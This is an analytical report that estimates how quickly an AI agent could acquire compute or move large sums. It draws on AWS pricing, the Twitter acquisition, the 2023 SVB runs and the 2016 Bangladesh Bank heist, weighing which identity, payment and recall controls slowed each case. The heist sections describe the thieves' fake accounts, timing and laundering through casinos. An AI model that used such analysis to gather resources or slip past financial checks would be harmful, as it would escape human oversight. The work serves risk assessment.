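In this example, a new company has money in its bank account and wants to rent AI chips. It can choose Nvidia's H100, at $5.191 per chip per hour in the US, or the newer B300, at $14.04. These are AWS's rates from July 2026. *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* said the next update was due in October, so current prices may differ.

AWS's cap of 256 machines, with eight chips each, comes to 2,048 chips. The most that one customer can use in a day is therefore worth

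2,048 × $5.191 × 24 ≈ $255,000

for H100s, or about $690,000 for B300s. The table assumes that every other seller has the same prices and the same cap as AWS. It counts four approvals per seller: the customer check, the quota or capacity, the contract, and the release of the payment by the company's bank. At $1 million the contract is the seller's standard online terms, which leaves three.

| Purchase | Sellers (H100) | Approvals (H100) | Sellers (B300) | Approvals (B300) |
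|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, used over two weeks | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| $100 million, used over 26 weeks | 3 | 12 | 1 | 4 |
| $100 million, used over four weeks | 14 | 56 | 6 | 24 |

The $1 million purchase could take two and a half days if opening the cloud account takes a day, getting the quota takes another and the payment takes 12 hours. A block of 64 H100 machines for two weeks costs about $893,000, and a small second block would use up most of the rest.

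But the company needs a way to pay AWS $893,000 at once. If it has only a card with a $50,000 limit, and the limit resets two business days after each purchase, spending $1 million takes 20 purchases, or about 40 business days. Arranging a bank payment with AWS beforehand would probably be faster, though AWS may want to know more about the company first.

A buyer spending $100 million has to decide how soon it wants to use the computing. One seller could in principle take the whole amount for B300s over 26 weeks, and because AWS charges in advance, the buyer could send the money within a day of the approvals. Using that much computing in four weeks would take about 10,600 B300s from six sellers. All six are unlikely to have about 1,800 chips each free at short notice for an unknown customer.

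An AI agent's ability to do many things at once could help here. Suppose each seller has an 80% chance of agreeing within a month, independently of the others. A buyer that needs six sellers and approaches only six has a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of getting them all. If it approaches ten, its chance of getting at least six rises to 97%. A small company would struggle to run ten negotiations at once, but an agent could do so easily. The independence assumption is optimistic, however. If one seller refuses because nobody can explain where the company's money came from, the other nine may well do the same.

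### The purchase of Twitter

Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter for about $44 billion is a good example of a very large order that became binding quickly. The dates are in both sides' public filings and announcements.

| Date in 2022 | Days since the offer | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | 0 | Musk's offer becomes public |
| 15 April | 1 | Twitter's board adopts a defence against a takeover |
| 21 April | 7 | Musk discloses $46.5 billion of financing commitments |
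| 25 April | 11 | The two sides sign a binding agreement |
| 2 June | 49 | The US waiting period for merger review ends |
| 13 September | 152 | Twitter's shareholders approve the sale |
| 27 October | 196 | Musk completes the purchase |

Musk saved time by skipping the usual investigation of Twitter's books before signing. He also offered 38% more than the share price on 1 April, which was before he disclosed that he had been buying Twitter's shares. A buyer in a hurry can often speed up a deal by offering a higher price.

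The board took the offer much more seriously once Musk had shown that he could fund it with bank loans and his own fortune. He was well known, and much of his wealth was in Tesla shares, which anyone could value. An unknown company run by an AI agent would first have to persuade banks to lend to it, which could take much longer than a week.

Musk tried to withdraw in July, and Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase. He went ahead in October, shortly before the trial was due to begin. The contract signed on day 11 was useful to Twitter because it could take a wealthy, identifiable person to court. A seller can't count on that when the buyer is a company with no history and no visible owner, so the seller has good reason to want the money first.

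## Checking the estimate against bank runs

In March 2023, customers of several American banks tried to withdraw tens of billions of dollars within a day or two. These runs are good evidence of how much money the payment system can move when genuine account holders are in a hurry.

### Two days at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), in Santa Clara, California, served technology start-ups and the venture capital firms that funded them. The clock times below are New York time and come from Kelly and Rose's *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

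| Time in March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8th, 4.06 p.m. | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on selling securities and a plan to raise capital |
| Wednesday 8th, 4.30 p.m. | Silvergate, a bank for crypto companies, announces that it will close |
| Thursday 9th | SVB's customers ask to withdraw $42 billion, and the bank expects over $100 billion more on Friday |
| Friday 10th, 11.39 a.m. | News breaks that regulators have closed SVB |

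The $42 billion of requests arrived within eight hours and equaled nearly 25% of the bank's roughly $166 billion in deposits, according to California's bank regulator, DFPI (2023). That averages $5.25 billion an hour, or about $88 million a minute. In Senate testimony for the same agency, Hewlett (2023) gave the period as 24 hours, which would lower the average to $1.75 billion an hour. The longer period may include customers who acted on Wednesday evening.

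The withdrawals expected at SVB on Friday came to another 62% of deposits, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023). Spread over eight hours, they would have exceeded $12 billion an hour. SVB closed first, so it is unknown whether it could have sent money that fast.

The $42 billion also includes some withdrawal requests that the bank never paid. Circle, for example, ordered its $3.3 billion of stablecoin reserves out on Thursday, but the money was still there when regulators closed the bank. Most of the other requests probably went through, because SVB ended Thursday with a cash balance of about minus $958 million, according to DFPI's *Order Taking Possession* (2023). At $5.25 billion an hour, that shortfall equals about 11 minutes of withdrawals.

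First Republic, a San Francisco bank with many customers in the same industries, provides firmer evidence because its figures measure money that left the bank. It lost $25 billion on Friday 10 March and $40 billion on the following Monday. Spread over an eight-hour day, Monday's outflow averages $5 billion an hour, close to the rate of requests at SVB.

The banks ran short of money while Fedwire, the system that carried most of these sums, still had ample capacity. Fedwire was handling more than $4 trillion a day in late 2022, so $42 billion was about 1% of a normal day's payments.

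### How earlier runs compare

The St. Louis Fed compared the 2023 runs with some of the worst since the Great Depression. The last column here shows each outflow divided by how long it lasted.

| Bank | Start of run | Insured share of deposits | Outflow | Business days | Average outflow per business day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 | 4.3% |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10.1% | 12 | 0.8% |
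| Wachovia | September 2008 | 61% | 4.4% | 15 | 0.3% |
| SVB | 9 March 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| Signature | 10 March 2023 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| First Republic | 10 March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 5 to 10 | 6% to 11% |

The comparison ends in 2023, so a later run may have been faster.

Customers with insured deposits have little reason to run, which helps explain why the 2008 runs were slow. But insurance can't explain the difference between Continental Illinois and SVB. Only 15% of Continental's deposits were insured, yet it lost deposits at about a sixth of SVB's pace.

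Slow payments can't explain much of that difference either. By 1977 a bank could send a wire through the Federal Reserve in a few minutes, and Continental sold software that let companies order transfers from their own computer terminals. An official at the time described the 1984 run as fast and electronic. It lasted seven business days, probably because customers decided to leave at different times.

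SVB's customers were much more alike. Many had the same venture capital backers, who advised them to withdraw, and they were in touch with one another during the run. At Signature, a New York bank, crypto companies had held a large share of deposits and were used to moving money instantly. Signature's customers took out $18.6 billion on 10 March in 1,600 withdrawals, averaging $11.6 million.

### Tracing the runs through payment records

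Bank balance sheets come out too rarely to capture a run that lasts two days. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used confidential records of payments between banks instead. For each bank and each day, they calculated

z = (n − μ) / σ

where n is the bank's net payments received that day, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that figure over the year to February 2023. They counted a bank as run on if z fell below −5 on any day from 9 to 14 March. For example, if a bank's net payments average zero with a standard deviation of $50 million, it has to lose more than $250 million in a day to qualify.

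The study also excluded payments to and from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to many banks, because an emergency loan to a troubled bank can arrive as an incoming payment and cancel out the withdrawals, hiding a run. It dropped banks that send fewer than 30 wires a day, because a single payment could distort their results, and banks that had already had such an extreme day in the previous year. Dropping these banks makes a false alarm unlikely, but the count would miss a slow run or a run on a very small bank.

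"Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time" found runs at 22 banks in March 2023, although only SVB and Signature failed that month. Five banks had a run on Friday 10 March and 19 had one on Monday 13 March, including some that had runs on both days. A few lost as much as 10% of their assets in a day.

*Anatomy of the Bank Runs in March 2023* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024) reports that the value of wires leaving these banks more than tripled, while the number of wires rose by only about 20%. Relatively few large depositors were therefore responsible for most of the outflow. Consumers' withdrawals would mostly have gone through ACH, the batch system, where Cipriani and colleagues saw almost no unusual activity. Their ACH data covers only the Federal Reserve's part of the system, roughly 60% by value.

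On Friday, the banks with runs sent about 90% of the day's outgoing money after noon in New York, just after the news of SVB's closure. Their payments to the largest US banks, those with more than $250 billion in assets, increased more than sixfold that day, while their payments to banks with under $100 billion rose by 90%. A customer needs another account to wire a balance to, and big companies often already have one at one of the largest banks.

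On Sunday evening the government guaranteed all deposits at SVB and Signature, but the runs on other banks continued on Monday. Those withdrawals were spread through the day, so they weren't simply orders customers had placed over the weekend.

Cipriani and colleagues revised the study in June 2026, keeping the count of 22 and adding that some of the money had left the banking system.

### Did apps and social media make the runs faster?

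Kelly and Rose estimate that newer technology can shorten a run by a couple of days at most. They dispute the view of regulators and many economists that banking apps and social media were partly to blame for the speed of the runs. Apps typically limit a customer's withdrawals to four or five figures per day, which is too little for a company moving $10 million, and corporate treasurers had been able to send wires electronically for decades.

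SVB's run would still have been unusually fast with a two-day delay. If customers had taken three business days to withdraw the first 25%, they would have withdrawn an average of 8.3% a day, nearly twice Continental's rate.

Kelly and Rose also point to five crypto platforms that had severe runs in 2022. Their customers used apps, had no deposit insurance and followed extensive discussion of the companies on Twitter. Yet these runs lasted ten days on average and drained about 21% of the platforms' funds. The comparison is useful but imperfect because a crypto platform's customers differ considerably from a bank's corporate depositors.

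Depositors who want to withdraw their money first have a good reason not to tell everyone else. Warnings about SVB circulated on WhatsApp, by email and in closed forums before they spread widely on Twitter. *Social Media Monitoring to Predict Bank Runs* (2026), an analysis of 160,000 tweets, found that the tone of tweets about SVB and Signature worsened before their runs. Twitter could therefore be a useful warning signal even if it didn't cause the runs, because the people tweeting may have been reacting to news that others already had.

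Kelly and Rose are convincing about how the money moved. The payment records support their account, which matters because Rose also wrote the St. Louis Fed's comparison, so the two papers aren't independent. They are less convincing if they are claiming that communication technology hardly mattered, because people can use a group chat to persuade many finance chiefs to order wires on the same morning.

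### Why the banks couldn't borrow as quickly

A bank facing a run needs cash faster than its loans to customers come due. US banks usually turn first to a Federal Home Loan Bank, then to the Federal Reserve's discount window. Both lend against collateral, meaning assets the lender can keep if the bank doesn't repay. Before lending, they must value the assets and get control of them.

SVB owned plenty of securities but had pledged too few to the discount window in advance. Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023) reports Michael Barr's account that Federal Reserve staff worked with the bank from Thursday afternoon into Friday morning to pledge as much as possible. SVB still couldn't cover its "cash letter", which Fortune (2023) describes as a list of cheques and other transactions that the Fed sends a bank to process.

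Customers could order withdrawals online at any hour, but the bank needed staff at several institutions to arrange a loan. Home loan banks also raise much of the money they lend by selling debt to investors, so a very large request late in the day may have to wait until the next morning.

If a bank has cash C, customers withdraw w an hour and the bank borrows b an hour, its money lasts

t = C / (w − b)

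as long as w is larger than b. Suppose a bank has $15 billion in cash and customers withdraw $5 billion an hour. Without borrowing, it runs out after three hours. If it can borrow $2 billion an hour from the start, it lasts five hours. If arranging the first loan takes four hours, the loan comes too late.

Most banks with runs borrowed in time. In the study by Cipriani and colleagues, almost all borrowed from home loan banks, and the median bank borrowed the equivalent of 3.5% of its assets from them. A few relied heavily on the discount window. About three quarters ended the week with more cash than they started with, and there was no sign of hurried securities sales.

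The Fed also made borrowing easier on 12 March by creating a programme that lent for up to a year against Treasury and agency securities at face value, even if their market price had fallen, according to testimony by the Federal Reserve (2023). First Republic eventually borrowed $109 billion through that programme and the discount window combined, and 11 large banks deposited another $30 billion with it. This money kept First Republic open for seven weeks after its run began, until a second run made it fail.

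The government-run bank that replaced SVB borrowed $126.5 billion from the discount window in two weeks, so the Fed could evidently lend more than SVB's customers had planned to withdraw that Friday. But some of those loans lacked full collateral, and the Fed might not have made them to the old SVB.

After the crisis, a working group of the Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and economists, proposed making banks pledge enough collateral in advance to cover all the money that could be withdrawn quickly. This would make banks much safer in a run. It would also let them pay out more in a day to any customer, including one whose payments an AI agent controls.

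### What carries over to an AI agent

Suppose an agent manages a company's cash and wants to move $1 billion to the company's account at another bank on a weekday. At the outflow rate seen in March 2023, $5 billion an hour, the transfer would take 12 minutes. One depositor could plausibly have that much, since SVB's ten largest customers held an average of $1.3 billion each. An estimate that a large bank would need days to wire $1 billion is therefore too slow, unless the bank has set a limit on the account or is short of cash.

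An agent in a different position from SVB's customers can't assume it could move money nearly this fast. Those customers had passed their identity checks long before, and they were moving their own money lawfully, often to accounts they already had. First Republic received deposits on 9 March, which suggests that some SVB customers also banked there. A company with only one account would first have had to open another, which can take weeks.

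The customers also had an obvious reason to move the money. A bank might hold a sudden $5 million payment to an unknown supplier for review, but it would easily understand why a company was emptying its account after bad news about the bank. Delaying such withdrawals also risks confirming the rumour that the bank can't pay.

In one day, SVB's customers asked to withdraw more than 100,000 times the estimated amount that the Spanish mule network moved on an average day. Both had access to fast bank payments, but only SVB's customers could send millions at a time from accounts in their own names.

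The bank runs aren't evidence of how fast an AI could make large purchases. Companies were moving most of the money between their own bank accounts, so no seller had to vet a buyer or find goods.

Faster thinking could matter more in a bank run than in a purchase, because the payment is quick and the decision is slow. If a company takes 72 hours to decide to leave a bank and one hour to wire its money out, deciding takes 72/73 of the total time. By Amdahl's law, faster thinking could make the whole process at most 73 times faster, compared with 1.11 times for the ten-day purchase at the start.

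If many companies let agents manage their cash, the agents could all read the same announcement and order withdrawals within minutes. SVB's bad news came out after 4 p.m. on a Wednesday, and most of the withdrawal requests didn't arrive until the next day. If agents had been sending the requests, SVB's managers might have had no time to arrange a loan. But the agents still couldn't have withdrawn more money than the bank had, however quickly they sent their orders.

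## Checking the estimate against the Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers tried to steal about $951 million from the account that Bangladesh's central bank held at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They got away with $81 million. Unlike the customers in the 2023 bank runs, who were moving their own money, these thieves had to get past most of the controls described in earlier sections.

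The most detailed account is the complaint that Bangladesh Bank (2019) filed in a New York court against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Manila bank that received the money. It gives one side's version, and RCBC denies taking part in any conspiracy. The clock times in the complaint are more reliable than its claims about motive, because they can be checked against banks' records. The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jon Chang Hyok* (2020), an indictment of three alleged members of a North Korean military intelligence agency, lists Bangladesh Bank among the hackers' targets.

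### Months of preparation, 36 minutes of payments

Someone opened five US dollar accounts at an RCBC branch on 15 May 2015, 265 days before the theft, with $500 in each. The account holders didn't exist and their driving licences were fake. RCBC's welcome letters to four of them came back undelivered that summer, but according to Bangladesh Bank nobody followed this up. The accounts sat unused until the theft. The hackers had entered Bangladesh Bank's network by March 2015, and eventually reached the computers it used to send payment orders over Swift.

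The hackers began sending orders at 8.55 p.m. in Dhaka on Thursday 4 February, which was still morning in New York. Bangladesh Bank had closed for the country's Friday and Saturday weekend. Over the next hour and a half they sent 36 orders, but the New York Fed rejected 35 because they lacked the correspondent bank's details. The hackers corrected and resent 34, apparently forgetting one. Those 34 and the one order that was complete from the start make up the 35 orders reported in most retellings, including newmoney's *Σαν σενάριο ταινίας*.

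The Fed paid five of the 35 payment orders, sending $20 million to Sri Lanka in one payment and $81 million to Manila in the other four. The Manila payments left New York between 12.26 and 1.02 p.m., a rate of about $135 million an hour. Silicon Valley Bank's customers requested withdrawals at almost 40 times that rate, so the thieves were far from the limits of the payment system.

### Why the Fed didn't pay the other 30 orders

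Accounts differ on why the 30 remaining orders, worth about $850 million, went unpaid. Reuters reported in 2016 that Fed staff looked at the orders more closely because the word "Jupiter" in the branch's street address happened to match the name of a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. Other accounts emphasise what the staff then noticed, which was that a central bank wanted to send hundreds of millions of dollars to private individuals.

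These explanations are compatible, since a chance match could have started a review that then found better reasons for suspicion. But the match doesn't explain why the Fed paid four orders to the same branch. When Bangladesh Bank later asked RCBC to stop one of those payments, it gave the recipient's address as 70 Jupiter Street. If the original order used the same address, the Fed didn't stop every payment that contained the word "Jupiter". The Fed stopped 89% of the money, but so much of this depended on luck that the figure is a poor guide to how much a bank would stop next time.

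The sources also disagree about which bank caught the Sri Lankan payment, which was addressed to a "Fundation". Bangladesh Bank credits the receiving bank, Pan Asia, whose staff noticed the spelling and the unusual size. newmoney credits a bank in the middle of the chain, which Reuters identified as Deutsche Bank. Bangladesh Bank has a reason to emphasise Pan Asia's caution in its complaint, because it makes RCBC look worse. Both banks probably played a part, because Pan Asia reportedly asked Deutsche Bank about the payment before releasing the money. The $20 million might therefore have been stopped even if the name had been spelled correctly.

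### The defenders' clock

The table measures time from the last of the four payments to Manila, at 1.02 p.m. New York time on Thursday. The times come from Bangladesh Bank's complaint.

| Hours since the last payment | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | The first money has reached the Manila accounts |
| 13 | $22.7 million leaves them for an account opened minutes earlier |
| 16 | An RCBC employee reports the suspicious transfers |
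| 17 | RCBC puts a hold on the accounts, then lifts it |
| 89 | The central bank asks RCBC to stop the payments |
| 103 | RCBC reads the requests |
| 104 to 106 | The remaining $58.2 million leaves the accounts |
| 109 | RCBC puts a new hold on the accounts, which now contain about $68,000 |

The New York Fed sent queries to Dhaka about the orders, but the central bank was closed. The hackers had also disabled the printer that normally produced a paper record of each Swift message. According to press reports from 2016, staff noticed the fault on Friday but also had trouble with the Swift terminal and couldn't read the Fed's queries until Saturday. By then the New York Fed had closed for the weekend. Dhaka reopened on Sunday and New York on Monday, but Monday was a Chinese New Year holiday in Manila, so Tuesday was the first day all three banks were open.

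The best chance to save the money came on Friday evening in Manila. RCBC's operations staff noticed large sums arriving in accounts with no history and had the accounts put on hold. The complaint says that sales managers then consulted the branch manager, who vouched for the customers as wealthy casino clients, and that a senior executive ordered the hold lifted. The complaint says the hold lasted about 45 minutes, but the times it gives are also consistent with 25. A Philippine court later convicted the branch manager of money laundering.

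The central bank's requests reached RCBC's Swift connection 15 hours before the remaining money began to move. Nobody at RCBC saw them at first, because someone had logged the bank off Swift early on Sunday. Bangladesh Bank alleges that this was deliberate, but a bank might also log off before a long weekend for innocent reasons. The next withdrawal is harder to explain, because it came on Tuesday, 73 minutes after RCBC read the requests at 9.11 a.m. The requests named three of the four accounts, which still held about $52 million.

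In the Lloyds data on British mule accounts, about half the money had gone within an hour, whereas in the Bangladesh Bank theft 72% was still in the first accounts after more than four days. Much of it then stayed in other accounts at RCBC until Wednesday or Thursday. The recall failed because RCBC didn't act on it, and a thief who moved the money even more slowly might still have succeeded.

| Control | Result | Share of the $951 million stopped |
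|---|---|---|
| Identity checks in Manila | Accepted false documents | None |
| Authentication of the orders | Passed, since they came through the central bank's own Swift connection | None |
| Format check at the New York Fed | Delayed the first Manila payment by about two and a half hours | None |
| Screening and review at the New York Fed | Left 30 orders unpaid | 89% |
| Questions about the Sri Lankan payment | Returned $20 million | 2% |
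| First hold in Manila | Lasted 45 minutes at most | None |
| Recall | Found about $68,000 | Less than 0.01% |

### From the accounts to the casinos

Philrem, a Manila money-transfer company, had nearly all of the $81 million converted into pesos. According to Bangladesh Bank, about $29 million then went to the Solaire casino and about $21 million to a company that ran casino gambling. Philrem's owners said they had delivered another $31 million or so in cash. Witnesses gave the Philippine Senate conflicting accounts of those deliveries, with totals that differed by about $17 million, so it is unclear who ended up with the cash.

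About $12 million reached Solaire's bank account on the day the money arrived in Manila. Gamblers played with chips bought with the money until 10 March, when the casino seized what was left, worth roughly $2.3 million. Philippine money-laundering law didn't cover casinos until the country's Congress extended it to them in 2017.

The theft is therefore weak evidence about how fast an AI agent could make large purchases. A casino keeps chips in stock and routinely sells large quantities of them to strangers. A machine-tool maker would have asked many more questions of a customer who had opened an account with $500 and then received $30 million.

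### Ten years of recovery

The operator of one casino business gave up about $15 million, which the Philippine government returned to Bangladesh. In November 2026 bdnews24.com reported that $66.4 million was still missing, which implies that the amount recovered was nearer $14.6 million, or 18% of what the thieves took.

On 18 September 2025 a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of the full $81 million from RCBC. Bangladeshi police announced the order three days later and said they had sent RCBC a copy, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025). A court in Bangladesh can't easily collect from a bank in Manila, and the missing total in the November 2026 report suggests it hasn't collected any money.

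The criminal case in Dhaka has made little progress. Naya Diganta's *আতিউরসহ অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন* describes a draft charge sheet against 64 people, including a former governor of the central bank. But on 25 November 2026 the police missed the deadline for their investigation report, and the court postponed the deadline for the hundredth time, to 30 December.

Bangladesh Bank moved its claim from federal to state court in New York in 2020. RCBC argued that the case didn't belong there, but the judge let it continue in January 2023. JD Supra lists that ruling among several in which New York courts have accepted cases against foreign banks whose only link to the state was a correspondent account. An appeal court dismissed three of the claims in February 2024 but let the rest of the case proceed, according to the Inquirer's *RCBC mulls over appeal of NY decision on Bangladesh cyberheist* (2024).

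The two sides were still gathering evidence in 2026. The court ordered another former governor, Ahsan Mansur, to testify that April, according to Sylhet Mirror's *Ahsan H Mansur to give deposition in New York court* (2026). On 21 April the judge let RCBC keep a group of documents sealed, partly because Philippine bank secrecy law appeared to forbid publishing them (Masley, *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, 2026).

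### What faster planning could have changed

The operation took 274 days from the opening of the accounts to the last reported cash delivery on 13 February. The hackers needed only about three hours of that time, or 0.05%, to get the four Manila payments made, so even an instant payment system would barely have shortened the operation.

Preparation took 265 of the 274 days. If an AI had cut that to 30 days, the whole operation would have taken 39 days, about a seventh of the actual time. It's unclear how much preparation time faster thinking could have saved. The accounts were ready long before anyone used them, so opening them didn't cause the wait. The hackers apparently spent much of that time studying the central bank's systems, and software might do that faster. But the thieves also needed people in Manila who would open accounts under false names, vouch for them and carry boxes of cash,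 and finding such people depends on trust as well as speed.

More careful planning would also have avoided the clerical mistakes, and complete orders would have passed the format check the first time, perhaps two and a half hours sooner. But the Fed might still have stopped them, because a central bank would have appeared to be sending almost $1 billion in one evening, much of it to individuals it had never paid.

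The thieves gained more from choosing the right days than they could have from faster payments. Choosing Thursday evening gave them more than four days before all three banks were open again. An AI could compare holiday calendars, but the people who planned this theft could too, so an AI would have added little.

AI might have made a bigger difference to the defence. No money left the first Manila accounts until 13 hours after the last payment from New York. Software in Dhaka that compared the Fed's queries with Bangladesh Bank's payment plans could have raised an alarm on Thursday night. Someone would still have had to answer the alarm and reach people with the authority to freeze the money in Manila.

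### What banks and Swift changed

Swift's network had worked as designed, since the orders came through a genuine customer's connection. In 2016 Swift responded with its Customer Security Programme, which sets minimum standards for the computers that banks use to reach the network. The first version had 16 mandatory controls and 11 advisory ones, and by 2025 there were 25 mandatory controls. Banks must declare each year whether they comply, and since 2021 they have needed an independent assessment to support this. Other banks can ask to see a bank's declaration before deciding how far to trust its orders.

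Swift also began offering banks a daily report of their payment messages through a separate channel, so that someone who tampers with a bank's own records can't hide the payments completely. The report would have helped Bangladesh Bank only if someone had read it during the weekend. In 2018 Swift added a service that compares outgoing orders with a bank's normal pattern and can hold unusual ones. It would have had a good chance of catching 36 orders sent after closing time.

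The New York Fed set up a 24-hour hotline for the foreign central banks that hold accounts with it. This addresses one of the simplest failures in the case, which was that staff in Dhaka knew on Saturday that something was wrong but couldn't reach anyone in New York. After the money had gone, the Philippine central bank fined RCBC 1 billion pesos, or about $20 million, which gives other banks a reason to take recall requests seriously.

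The new controls didn't end this kind of theft. The US Department of Justice indictment also lists attacks on banks in Taiwan in 2017, Mexico in 2018 and Malta in 2019. The Taiwanese bank recovered nearly all of the roughly $60 million the hackers had sent abroad. North Korean hackers have since focused more on cryptocurrency, where there may be no receiving bank to question a payment. They stole more than 18 times as much from Bybit in 2025 as they had from Bangladesh Bank.
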